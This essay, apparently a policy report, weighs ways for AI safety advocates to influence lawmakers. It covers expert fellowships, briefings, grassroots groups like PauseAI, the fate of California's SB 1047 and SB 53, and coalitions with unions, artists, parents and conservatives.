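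Ninety-one percent of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides with more years in Congress were no more accurate, and a close election made little difference. Aides were more accurate if they relied more on liberal and mass-membership groups, such as unions and environmental organizations, than on business and conservative ones. They also tended to assume that voters agreed with them. The gap between the errors of aides who favored a policy and those who opposed it ranged from 17 percentage points on infrastructure to 36 on guns.

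Because these patterns can't show whether lobbyists misled the aides, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues ran two experiments within the survey. In one, they asked aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents, compared with 34 percent when the writers were ordinary constituents and 29 percent when they were members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Over a third of the aides assigned the nonprofit's letters called them not at all representative.

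The other experiment estimated donors' influence without requiring any aide to admit to it. Half the aides saw a list of four sources, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The rest saw the same list plus a group that had given money to their member. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent had gained a new perspective from a donor group. But the standard error was 0.27, so the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all. The aides also credited close to three of the other four sources on average, so donors may have been no more influential than the others.

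Only 101 people answered, a response rate of 9.6 percent, and each group in the letter experiment had between 17 and 36 of them. None of the questions was about AI. Still, the letter result is a fairly direct warning for advocates on either side of the argument over movements. Aides seem to discount organized citizens even when nobody has accused them of being fake. They listen more to a workforce based in the district. This favors Leicht's narrow groups over a general safety campaign, but it also favors an AI company with a local data center.

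The survey results on contact are evidence against relying on specialists alone. An expert can explain to an office how developers test a model, but probably knows no better than anyone else what people in the district think. If aides underestimate support for AI rules as badly as they did for gun checks, someone who represents voters will have to tell them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll that found 91 percent support for AI guardrails, and support that high is easy to underestimate.

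### Fellowships, institutes and a caucus

Fellowships are the most developed way of putting experts into government. TechCongress, a technology policy nonprofit, sends people with technical careers to work in Congress for about a year. They write memos, research bills and help plan hearings, and equal numbers go to Democratic and Republican offices, according to TechCongress's (2026) announcement of its latest cohort. *Where They're Serving* (TechCongress, 2026) lists 15 fellows in that cohort, the program's sixteenth, and some of them work on subjects far from AI safety. By mid-2025, TechCongress had placed 123 fellows, 30 of whom became full-time congressional staff.

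The Horizon Fellowship, which is closer to the safety coalition's concerns, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Pay ranges from $78,000 to over $190,000, according to a notice Rutgers carried for its students. Congress has 535 voting members and well over a hundred committees and subcommittees, so the two programs together reach only a small fraction of its offices in any year.

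Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied new technologies for both parties since the 1970s. Congress closed the office in 1995, after Newt Gingrich became Speaker of the House. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding that capacity. A permanent office would take longer to create than a fellowship and couldn't campaign for anyone's bill. But Congress would pay its staff, and their knowledge would stay in Congress beyond the length of a fellowship.

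Some members have started to act on their own. In September a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to advance AI guardrails, calling recent events "warning shots" (letter in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, then advertised for an aide to work only on AI in the next Congress, which Irwin expects other members to copy. In December he and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, moved to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek reports it would be the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI.

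A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators that can't amend or block a bill, but it gives lobbyists a list of allies. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, its members have announced that they would use help if they got it. An analyst can therefore write one briefing for a dozen offices without first searching for offices that might want it.

Governments can also employ experts directly, in AI institutes. Britain set up the first in November 2023, building on a task force with £100 million in funding, and hired more than 100 technical staff to test frontier models. The United States followed with a much smaller body. Both institutes give officials knowledge that does not come from developers' own reports, but they depend on companies for access to models and cannot forbid a release.

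### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a London nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried to win political allies where few existed. By its own account, one staff member briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, roughly a third of them from the House of Commons and the rest from the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, including a former defence secretary and a former AI minister.

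ControlAI's approach is closer to persuasion than to subsidy, and Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to spend little time on legislators without a position. The approach makes sense if most legislators have no position because nobody has talked to them. But signing is much easier for a legislator than influencing a bill. At the end of 2025 the British government had still not introduced the law it promised in its 2024 election manifesto.

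*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials, sorts policymakers by whether they have heard of catastrophic risk, believe in it, act on it, or will act on it even to their own disadvantage. Forty members of Congress, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and only about three would reach the last category. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that one meeting changes much. Ten-minute doorstep conversations, the best-tested method of changing opinions, shift attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and a minister's chief of staff with twenty other priorities is a harder audience than most householders. Officials need to hear the same thing several times from people who don't work together, so groups that seem redundant are useful.

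### Three researchers for every advocate

If repeated conversation moves officials, the American safety coalition may have hired too many researchers and too few advocates. In 2025 an advocate with three years' experience in US AI governance estimated that the field employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought the field should have more advocates than researchers, and his estimate has since become a standard argument for shifting money into lobbying.

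He based the estimate on LinkedIn and the websites of relevant organizations, sorting people by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one category and government relations and communications staff in the other, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He made quick judgments about borderline people and did not publish the list, though anyone could repeat the exercise. He also left out his own group's ten staff, all of whom he expected to need new jobs soon because most of the large donors in AI safety had declined to fund the group.

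His omissions don't change the result much. Adding his ten colleagues to the advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1, and adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he also excluded, raises it back to 3.4. If every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as good at it as a professional, the ratio falls to about 2.8. His categories are a bigger weakness. He excluded government employees, so an expert working in a congressional office isn't counted. A think tank fellow counts as a researcher even if she spends her days with congressional aides. The count also predates the political money of 2026.

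He argued that the ratio is wrong by comparing research to surveying on a building site. One surveyor can help a thousand builders lay out a neighborhood, but if two people have a year to build houses, neither should survey full time. The value of research likewise depends on how many advocates bring it to officials, he argued, and most research doesn't discuss any particular law.

The comparison holds for abstract research but not for all research. Hall and Deardorff count policy analysis for a sympathetic office as lobbying, and often as the most useful kind. A researcher who stops writing about the long-term future of AI and starts answering a committee's questions about incident reporting has moved to the other side of his comparison while remaining a researcher. That would probably do more good than retraining her to network at receptions. The evidence is better that the coalition has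 too few people meeting policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### Hidden influence and resistance

Critics have been suspicious of outside funding for the people who advise legislators. Politico reported in October 2023 that money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and agencies. Critics in the article feared that the network would prioritize speculative catastrophes over present harms and favor leading developers with ties to the funder. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an unofficial and rather weak source, lists $2.9 million in seed funding from Open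 Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, in 2023.

Outside groups have long supported the work of congressional staff. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and lobbyists who draft speeches are doing aides' work. Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow works inside the office, so colleagues may treat her advice as neutral. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' finding on personal opinions suggests that an adviser who expects a catastrophe could easily overestimate how many voters share that view, without intending to mislead. Placing fellows with both parties and publishing who pays them would partly address this concern.

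Secrecy would make the problem worse. The head of CeSIA writes that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely in private obscure the subject in public. The advocate who made the staffing estimate saw no benefit in hiding it, even successfully. Officials who believe that a group is an ordinary national security think tank have no special reason to call it in an AI emergency, and they would have reason to distrust it if they learned otherwise.

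Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, made a broader version of the criticism while working at OpenAI. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its normal activities increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments, recruits students and prefers to hire people who share its worries. He argued that outsiders can't check the community's motives, so they judge it by its effect on the balance of power and resist it. His examples of this resistance were press investigations of the community's funding and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI.

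Ngo accepted that the community, like anyone, needs some influence to achieve anything. He advised it to work more on informing the public and on preventing anyone from gaining too much power through AI, and to care more about whether officials are competent than whether they already worry about AI. That advice fits a fellowship that selects for skill better than one that selects for belief. It also partly conflicts with Leicht's advice, because informing the public is close to what Leicht wanted funders to avoid.

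A later commenter on the post argued that American politics would polarize AI safety once voters cared about it, however considerate advocates were. Events since 2024 only partly support this. Investors' opposition has become an organized election campaign, as Ngo might have predicted, but the House caucus has a Republican founder and the proposals now before Congress do not all come from one party. It is also hard to tell how much advocates' behavior contributed to the backlash, because companies facing costly rules would have resisted even considerate advocates.

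### Turnover and changes of government

AI companies can hire away the people that safety funders train. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. Little systematic evidence exists on how common such moves are. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) traced 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job had mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirected them. But these were senior officials with established careers, and fellows in their first policy job may behave differently.

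The results of the two main fellowships are hard to compare. Longterm Wiki says that more than 90 percent of Horizon's fellows moved into full-time policy or government work, which can include think tanks. About a quarter of TechCongress fellows had become full-time congressional staff by 2025. Since Crosson and colleagues found that the benefits come from experience, a placement loses much of its value if the fellow leaves after a year. Funding a third or fourth year for a fellow already in a committee office might be more useful than funding a new one.

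Officials can also lose interest faster than staff leave. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's November 2023 summit, which had "safety" in its title, with the Paris meeting of early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report safety tests. That order, a product of access to the Biden administration, had lasted less than fifteen months.

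Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, suggests ways of working through such periods. Advocates can back measures that also serve a government's other goals, provided they are honest about it. Plans for responding to an AI-enabled cyberattack, for example, should appeal even to ministers who care only about national security. Advocates can also draft rules in advance and wait for an incident to revive interest. The incidents of 2026 were the kind of opening she had in mind, and groups with draft bills ready in July were better placed than those that started writing in August.

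Placing experts with legislators of both parties gives some protection against changes in party control, which placing them in an administration does not. In January, Whitesides and Beyer will join the House majority and Moran will move to the minority. If the House changes hands again in 2028, the caucus will still have a founder in the majority, provided Moran is reelected.

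## The case for mass-membership organizations

A briefing can convince a legislator without giving her a political reason to act. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI's leaders concluded that politicians already get good arguments and draft laws from experts, but lack a body of voters who will notice whether they use them. The leaders want to build that body of voters from local chapters whose members stay for years.

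PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients after losing money only if everyone else lost money too. A politician who warns about AI by himself takes a similar risk, but with a large movement behind him he would not be alone.

### What happened to SB 1047

Supporters of a movement often point to SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than a hundred trillion trillion calculations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties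 or damage of $500 million or more, and the state attorney general could have sued those who did not.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. They argued that it would hurt open-source AI and that the federal government should handle the issue. In August Wiener accepted amendments, several of them suggested by Anthropic, that removed a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, saying that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of how people used them.

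One advocate of movement-building argued in 2026 that AI companies had fought a proposal even though it was the sort of moderate measure safety groups had always recommended. He thought that weakening proposals to suit the industry gains nothing, and that the coalition should work on public opinion until a pause in AI development is at least a serious option.

The veto does support part of this argument. Specialist groups got the bill through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. He had national ambitions, wealthy opponents of the bill to consider, and little reason to think voters would punish him. Chapters in every part of the state might have given him reason to expect that they would.

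Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, and Newsom signed it as SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Large frontier developers must now publish their safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It drops the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. So a moderate proposal did become law without a mass movement, but only after losing the parts that would have cost the companies most.

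### From chapters to mailing lists

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the sociologist Theda Skocpol identified 58 American associations that had at some point enrolled at least one percent of the country's adults, or of its men or women if they admitted only one sex. Most were federations with local chapters, state bodies and a national office, much like American government. Members elected their officers, sent delegates to conventions, and paid dues that supported all three levels. A federation could therefore take a national position and have someone the local congressman knew argue for it in his district. In 1944, for example, the American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted much of the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, and had its local posts press Congress to pass it.

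From the 1960s on, people who wanted to change national policy more often set up a Washington office with professional staff and a donor list. Skocpol gave several reasons. Congress was hiring many more aides, so lobbyists had more people to brief. Foundations offered grants, and direct mail let groups raise money without holding meetings. Many Americans also turned away from the old associations, which had commonly excluded Black members or separated men and women. Skocpol credited the newer groups with real gains and did not want the segregated lodges back. But she argued that the newer groups gave ordinary people few chances to lead and gave their own leaders little reason to talk to anyone outside the educated middle class.

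Most American AI safety groups resemble the newer kind, and their funding makes this likely. A group that can pay its staff from three or four large gifts doesn't need dues, and recruiting members takes time that it could spend on research or lobbying. Even a drive for mass support can take this form. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks visitors to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown, with backing from online creators who have a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collects the names to deliver to lawmakers and asks for a postal code so that each signature can go to the right representative. A signer can do all this in a minute without ever meeting another signer.

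### Mobilizing and organizing

The political scientist Hahrie Han calls this kind of work mobilizing and distinguishes it from organizing. Mobilizers make an action easy so that as many people as possible will take it. Organizers try to turn some of those people into leaders. They give members a task that several of them have to do together, make them responsible for the result, and coach them afterward.

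*How Organizations Develop Activists* (Han, 2014) compares pairs of chapters within two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. The paired chapters worked in similar communities but differed in how many people they got to take part. Some of the weaker chapters depended on what Han called lone wolves, a few knowledgeable volunteers who wrote the public comments and legal briefs themselves. The most active chapters combined mobilizing, which brought in large numbers of people, with organizing, which produced leaders who could recruit and train the next ones. Because Han matched the communities, a friendlier setting can't easily explain the difference. Still, she compared only a small number of chapters, and she measured participation rather than laws passed. Good volunteers may also make it easier for leaders to delegate, so strong participation may be partly a cause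 of good organizing as well as a result.

PauseAI both mobilizes and organizes. Its members use an online tool that sends a personalized email to a politician in under a minute. In its first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, twelve national chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. This kind of mobilizing is of doubtful value if politicians discount letters from organized citizens as readily as the congressional aides surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did. PauseAI's leaders reply that the emails only need to show that voters care, and that experienced volunteers make the argument in person.

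Its conference in Brussels was closer to organizing. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter and started a group of volunteer lawyers to look into suing governments for negligence over AI.

PauseAI Global calls itself a federation, but its members have less power than the Legion's did. Each chapter adopts a common charter, which it may add to but not contradict. The central organization owns the brand and can withdraw a chapter's right to use it. A small paid team makes the main decisions, with advice from a council of senior volunteers. Central control is a sensible defense against the drift toward other causes that Leicht predicted. It may also make members less willing to do hard work, if Han is right that people commit more when they are responsible for the result.

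### What members can supply

Grants raise money faster than dues. Suppose an American organization had 50 chapters with 200 members each, and every member paid $50 a year. It would collect $500,000 annually and need 80 years to match Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action. But no single donor could shut it down or make it change its demands, and rivals could not plausibly claim that it spoke for one company.

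PauseAI US, a separate organization, asks its volunteer local group leaders for five to ten hours a week. According to the recruitment notice *Local Group Leader*, it was active in 20 cities. With one leader in each, that would total 100 to 200 hours a week, equivalent to three to five full-time staff. The leaders' work includes recruiting, collecting signatures, building relationships with the local press, and lobbying elected officials.

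Where members live matters as much as how many hours they volunteer. The House has 435 districts, and an office is more likely to meet with people who live in its own. A fellow on a committee's staff can draft an amendment, while an organization with local members can tell a representative that forty of his constituents met last week and want to know how he will vote. Members who already know each other can also go back if he breaks a promise. This could be useful after a law passes, when companies ask for exemptions, though volunteers would probably need experts to tell them which exemptions matter.

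### Size in late 2026

PauseAI's leaders say that they spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and the middle of 2026. By then the organization had national groups in more than fifteen countries, most of them run by volunteers according to PauseAI, and about 200 people a month were applying to help. The French chapter, the strongest, had over 100 paying members, paid staff, and ten local groups launched since December. PauseAI's leaders also said that their money would run out in October 2026 and that they needed at least $300,000 a year to survive. In late November, Vael Gates, founder of the grassroots group Humans in Control, was still warning that such groups were badly short of money. Gates (2026) added in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that new funding would be useful in weeks rather than months.

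The best series of turnout figures comes from London. Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023, according to its director (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On February 28, 2026, PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers at an event it held with several other groups, and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI (PauseAI, 2026). The next big march, from the BBC to Downing Street on November 21, drew hundreds of people according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, and about 1,000 according to Mills (2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). American protests can be much smaller. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

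Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a campaign for a march in Washington to demand a treaty banning superintelligence. The organizers think a small march sends the wrong message, so they will set a date only if 100,000 people pledge to attend. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 had done so, according to the campaign's *March to Stop Superintelligence*. The threshold means nobody who pledges risks standing on the National Mall with only a few hundred others. It does not solve Olson's free-rider problem, since a person who wants the march to happen can still leave the pledging to everyone else.

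The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition is a more modest model. Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded it to press for federal legislation and an international treaty on frontier AI. In April he wrote in PublicSource, a local news site, that only a mass movement on the scale of the push for nuclear disarmament could change AI's course, and that it could start in Pittsburgh. Later that year, the coalition's members included two unions with about 1,000 members each, the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats, and an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University. Most people in these groups joined for other reasons, and probably few have been to a meeting about AI. But the unions already have officers, dues and a way to reach their members, which PauseAI has had to build from scratch in every city. Blair calls the coalition nonpartisan, and that claim would be more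 credible if a Republican club joined.

Organizers of a national walkout on October 20 drew on other groups' members on a larger scale. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that one of the rallies took place outside OpenAI's headquarters.

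### The data-center votes

These groups played no part in the largest local campaigns about AI in 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). The anger also reached candidates' races, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits it with helping Democrats.

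Supporters of a movement can fairly say these results show that Americans will act on AI, but the results are weaker evidence that Americans will act on AI safety. Opponents of data centers talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. People who live near a proposed site have a lot to lose, there are few enough of them to meet, and a ballot measure gives them a deadline and a simple way to act. In Olson's terms they are a concentrated interest, at least compared with everybody who might suffer from a badly tested model. A town's vote against a data center also sets no rules for AI models, and the developer can build somewhere else.

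Safety groups disagree about how closely to work with data-center opponents. PauseAI avoids general anti-AI campaigns, partly because it fears some will turn violent and partly because it thinks the industry is trying to portray data-center opponents as saboteurs or foreign agents. The advocate who drew the lesson from SB 1047 takes a friendlier view. He thinks safety specialists lose more than they gain by correcting residents' mistakes about issues such as water use, and that both sides already dislike the idea of a few companies deciding everything. Any partnership would have to deal with the unions, which are split over data centers because their members build them.

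AI safety groups may find it easier to copy the ballot campaign than to find a comparable grievance. About half of American states let citizens put laws to a vote, and a statewide measure on testing frontier models would give chapters an election-day deadline.

### Organizers, abstract harm and time

What these organizations lack most is people who know how to run a chapter. PauseAI says that most of its early volunteers were new to organizing, that some local groups died when one person moved away, and that new recruits now arrive faster than it can absorb them. In September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2030, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, according to Foot. Even on the higher estimate, the November march drew about 1,000 people, or at most one for every twenty sign-ups. Many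 of the others live far from London, and some may yet join a local group, but so far the sign-ups seem to have added more to the mailing list than to the active membership. One suggested remedy is to pair AI safety volunteers with experienced organizers from other causes, such as animal welfare.

Recruiting is also harder when nobody can point to the damage. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, with applicants who withdrew. The two groups believed in the cause about equally, but those who went had stronger ties to other participants and more experience of activism. If that holds for AI, sharper warnings about extinction will recruit fewer people than friends who are already going. Chapters have also tried starting with more familiar concerns. One of PauseAI's campaigns in 2026 opened with the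 slogan "AI is not just coming for your job" before turning to catastrophic risk. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that people who came to the February march because of art, labor or democracy agreed on slowing AI down, though they may agree on less once a government offers a specific bill.

Time is the most serious obstacle. If Mills's figure for November is right, turnout in London roughly tripled in nine months, and at that pace it would take nearly three more years to reach 100,000. If the true November number was only a few hundred, turnout may have hardly grown. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the money would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, but no AI group has yet grown at that speed and kept its members.

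Other movements have grown quickly. The American Legion had more than 800,000 members within about a year of its founding in 1919, because veterans already knew each other and had a common claim on the government. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) looks for lessons in the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race, which started with a four-page appeal in 1980. In June 1982 the campaign helped draw about a million people to a rally in New York, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them. It spread through churches, town meetings and existing peace groups, much as Blair hopes to work through unions. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but the United States kept building nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign pushed President Reagan toward the arms treaties he later signed.

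How much the delay matters depends on how long the debate over AI policy lasts. Someone who expects AI to escape human control by 2028 would gain little from a chapter that won't be ready until 2029, and should probably put the money into people who can influence this Congress. But if AI is like most of the federal issues Baumgartner and colleagues followed, Congress will still be arguing about it, or about repealing what it has passed, when the chapters are ready.

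## The case for a broad alliance with unions, artists and parents

Chapters take years to grow, so some advocates would rather work through organizations that already have members. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wrote to House members in 2025 on behalf of 63 unions and 15 million working people.

An alliance with unions gets around Olson's free-rider problem because nurses and actors already pay union dues for other reasons. Their unions' lobbyists, lawyers and local officers can take on AI at little extra cost. The members also have more at stake. A voice actor who could lose $40,000 of work a year has far more reason to write to a senator than the citizen with $50 at stake in the earlier example. In return, the safety coalition can offer technical knowledge, draft bills and money.

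These groups also have standing, both in court and with legislators. A court will hear an author whose book a company copied, but rarely someone who fears a future catastrophe. A legislator who suspects a think tank's motives has little reason to suspect those of a mother whose son has died. Leicht recommended narrow groups for similar reasons, but he wanted each to keep to its own subject, while supporters of a broad alliance want the groups to press for some of the same rules.

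### Unions

Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. IATSE, which represents stage and film crews, lists worker surveillance, digital impersonation, discriminatory hiring and job loss among the dangers that states have begun to address. The journalists' union, NewsGuild-CWA (2025), told senators that it did not oppose AI and had won more than three dozen contracts covering its use. The Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO, have better relations with Republicans, and their president spoke at the party's 2024 convention.

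Unions have done less on frontier models. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead 40 organizations that sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the center of AI legislation, but the letter was about employers' use of AI, not the testing of new models. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Signing such a letter takes a safety group almost no effort and gives it some claim to the unions' help later.

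At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, union leaders called for significant regulation of AI, though Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) noted that they also see jobs in building data centers.

### Performers, writers and musicians

Creative workers were among the first to win enforceable limits on AI. Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118. The writers' contract bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI, and it requires studios to tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital replicas of real performers. If a studio creates a synthetic performer who doesn't resemble a real one, it only has to notify the union and bargain. Neither contract stopped studios from training AI on members' past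 work, although the writers reserved the right to challenge it.

Union contracts bind only the employers who sign them, and AI developers had not, so the unions also went to state legislatures. In 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from unauthorized imitation. On September 17, Governor Newsom signed two California bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. The union had also urged him to sign SB 1047, the frontier AI bill, though it gave artists no special protection. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians had done the same in an open letter. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

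The episode shows that performers can be persuaded to support frontier rules, but also that a politician may be able to refuse those rules at little political risk despite that support. Newsom gave the performers what they most wanted and vetoed the frontier rules. A year later he did roughly the reverse, signing SB 53 and then vetoing a bill on children's chatbots sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. A governor can deal with each partner separately, even when the partners sign statements together.

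Individual artists have sometimes gone further than their organizations. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am signed a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A union's endorsement counts for more than a celebrity's signature, which commits nobody else, because the union has to defend its endorsement to its members.

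British creative workers campaigned against a December 2024 government proposal to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album, and national newspapers carried the same slogan on their front pages. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, persuaded the Lords to vote repeatedly for a rule requiring developers to disclose which works they had used. The government used its majority in the Commons to remove the rule each time. The resulting law, passed in June 2025, only required ministers to study the question and report back.

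In that report, published in March 2026, the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option. It had received more than 11,000 responses to its proposal, and only about 3 percent supported the opt-out. The campaign had stopped the exception, at least for the time being, but it had not won the disclosure rule. Existing law also protects artists less than they had hoped. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which had trained its image model outside Britain.

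The campaign may also have slowed rules on frontier AI. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had postponed a short bill on testing advanced models in favor of a broader one that would also cover copyright. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including not wanting to get ahead of the Trump administration. Still, a safety group that ties its bill to a more contentious issue should expect to wait until that issue is settled.

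American artists have had more success in court. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. The settlement shows that people with a legal claim can win large sums from an AI company. But Anthropic is also the safety coalition's largest known donor. This is a problem for the alliance, because artists might reasonably ask whether the coalition would side with them in the next case.

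Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that creative work belongs in AI safety. They cite a study that found a 21 percent drop in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and a 17 percent drop for image creation after image generators did. They recommend collective licensing, so that artists are paid when developers train on their work. They also argue that people influence society partly through their labor, so replacing that labor could weaken human control over institutions. This argument connects an illustrator's lost commissions to the fears of safety researchers, although collective licensing would not help anyone determine whether a model was dangerous.

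### Parents, churches and conservatives

Child-safety groups want limits on what chatbots may say to minors and want families to be able to sue. They bring to a coalition bereaved parents and the lawsuits those parents have filed. When OpenAI proposed its own child-safety measure for the California ballot, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and others asked the company to withdraw it. They argued that it would limit families' right to sue, and noted that at least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. But Common Sense Media had agreed in January to back the measure jointly with OpenAI, so the industry can also find partners among children's advocates.

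Some of these groups have moved well beyond children's issues. In its petition *Tell Congress*, Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns for safer online platforms, asks Congress for standards for frontier AI companies, auditors embedded in those companies, and a regulator that can block dangerous models.

Conservative groups want states to keep their own laws, and many distrust the large technology companies because of how social media platforms handled speech during the pandemic. They have access to Republicans that unions and consumer groups mostly lack. In May 2026, more than 60 of President Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), a stricter demand than most consumer groups have made. Another signer, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early Tea Party organizer and now runs the Alliance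 for Secure AI. Its website counts jobs lost to AI, and the total had passed 127,000 by April 2026 (Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*).

Religious groups overlap with both camps. Their main concerns are children and exploitation, and they can reach congregations that are unlikely to invite a safety researcher to speak. So far they have mostly defended state laws and rarely asked for testing of frontier models.

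### How the alliance defeated the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican leaders were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority if every provision affects the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes opposing groups warning that states with AI laws could lose access to the whole $42 billion broadband program, not only the $500 million of new money. This gave senators with no opinion about AI a reason to consider how the moratorium would affect rural voters.

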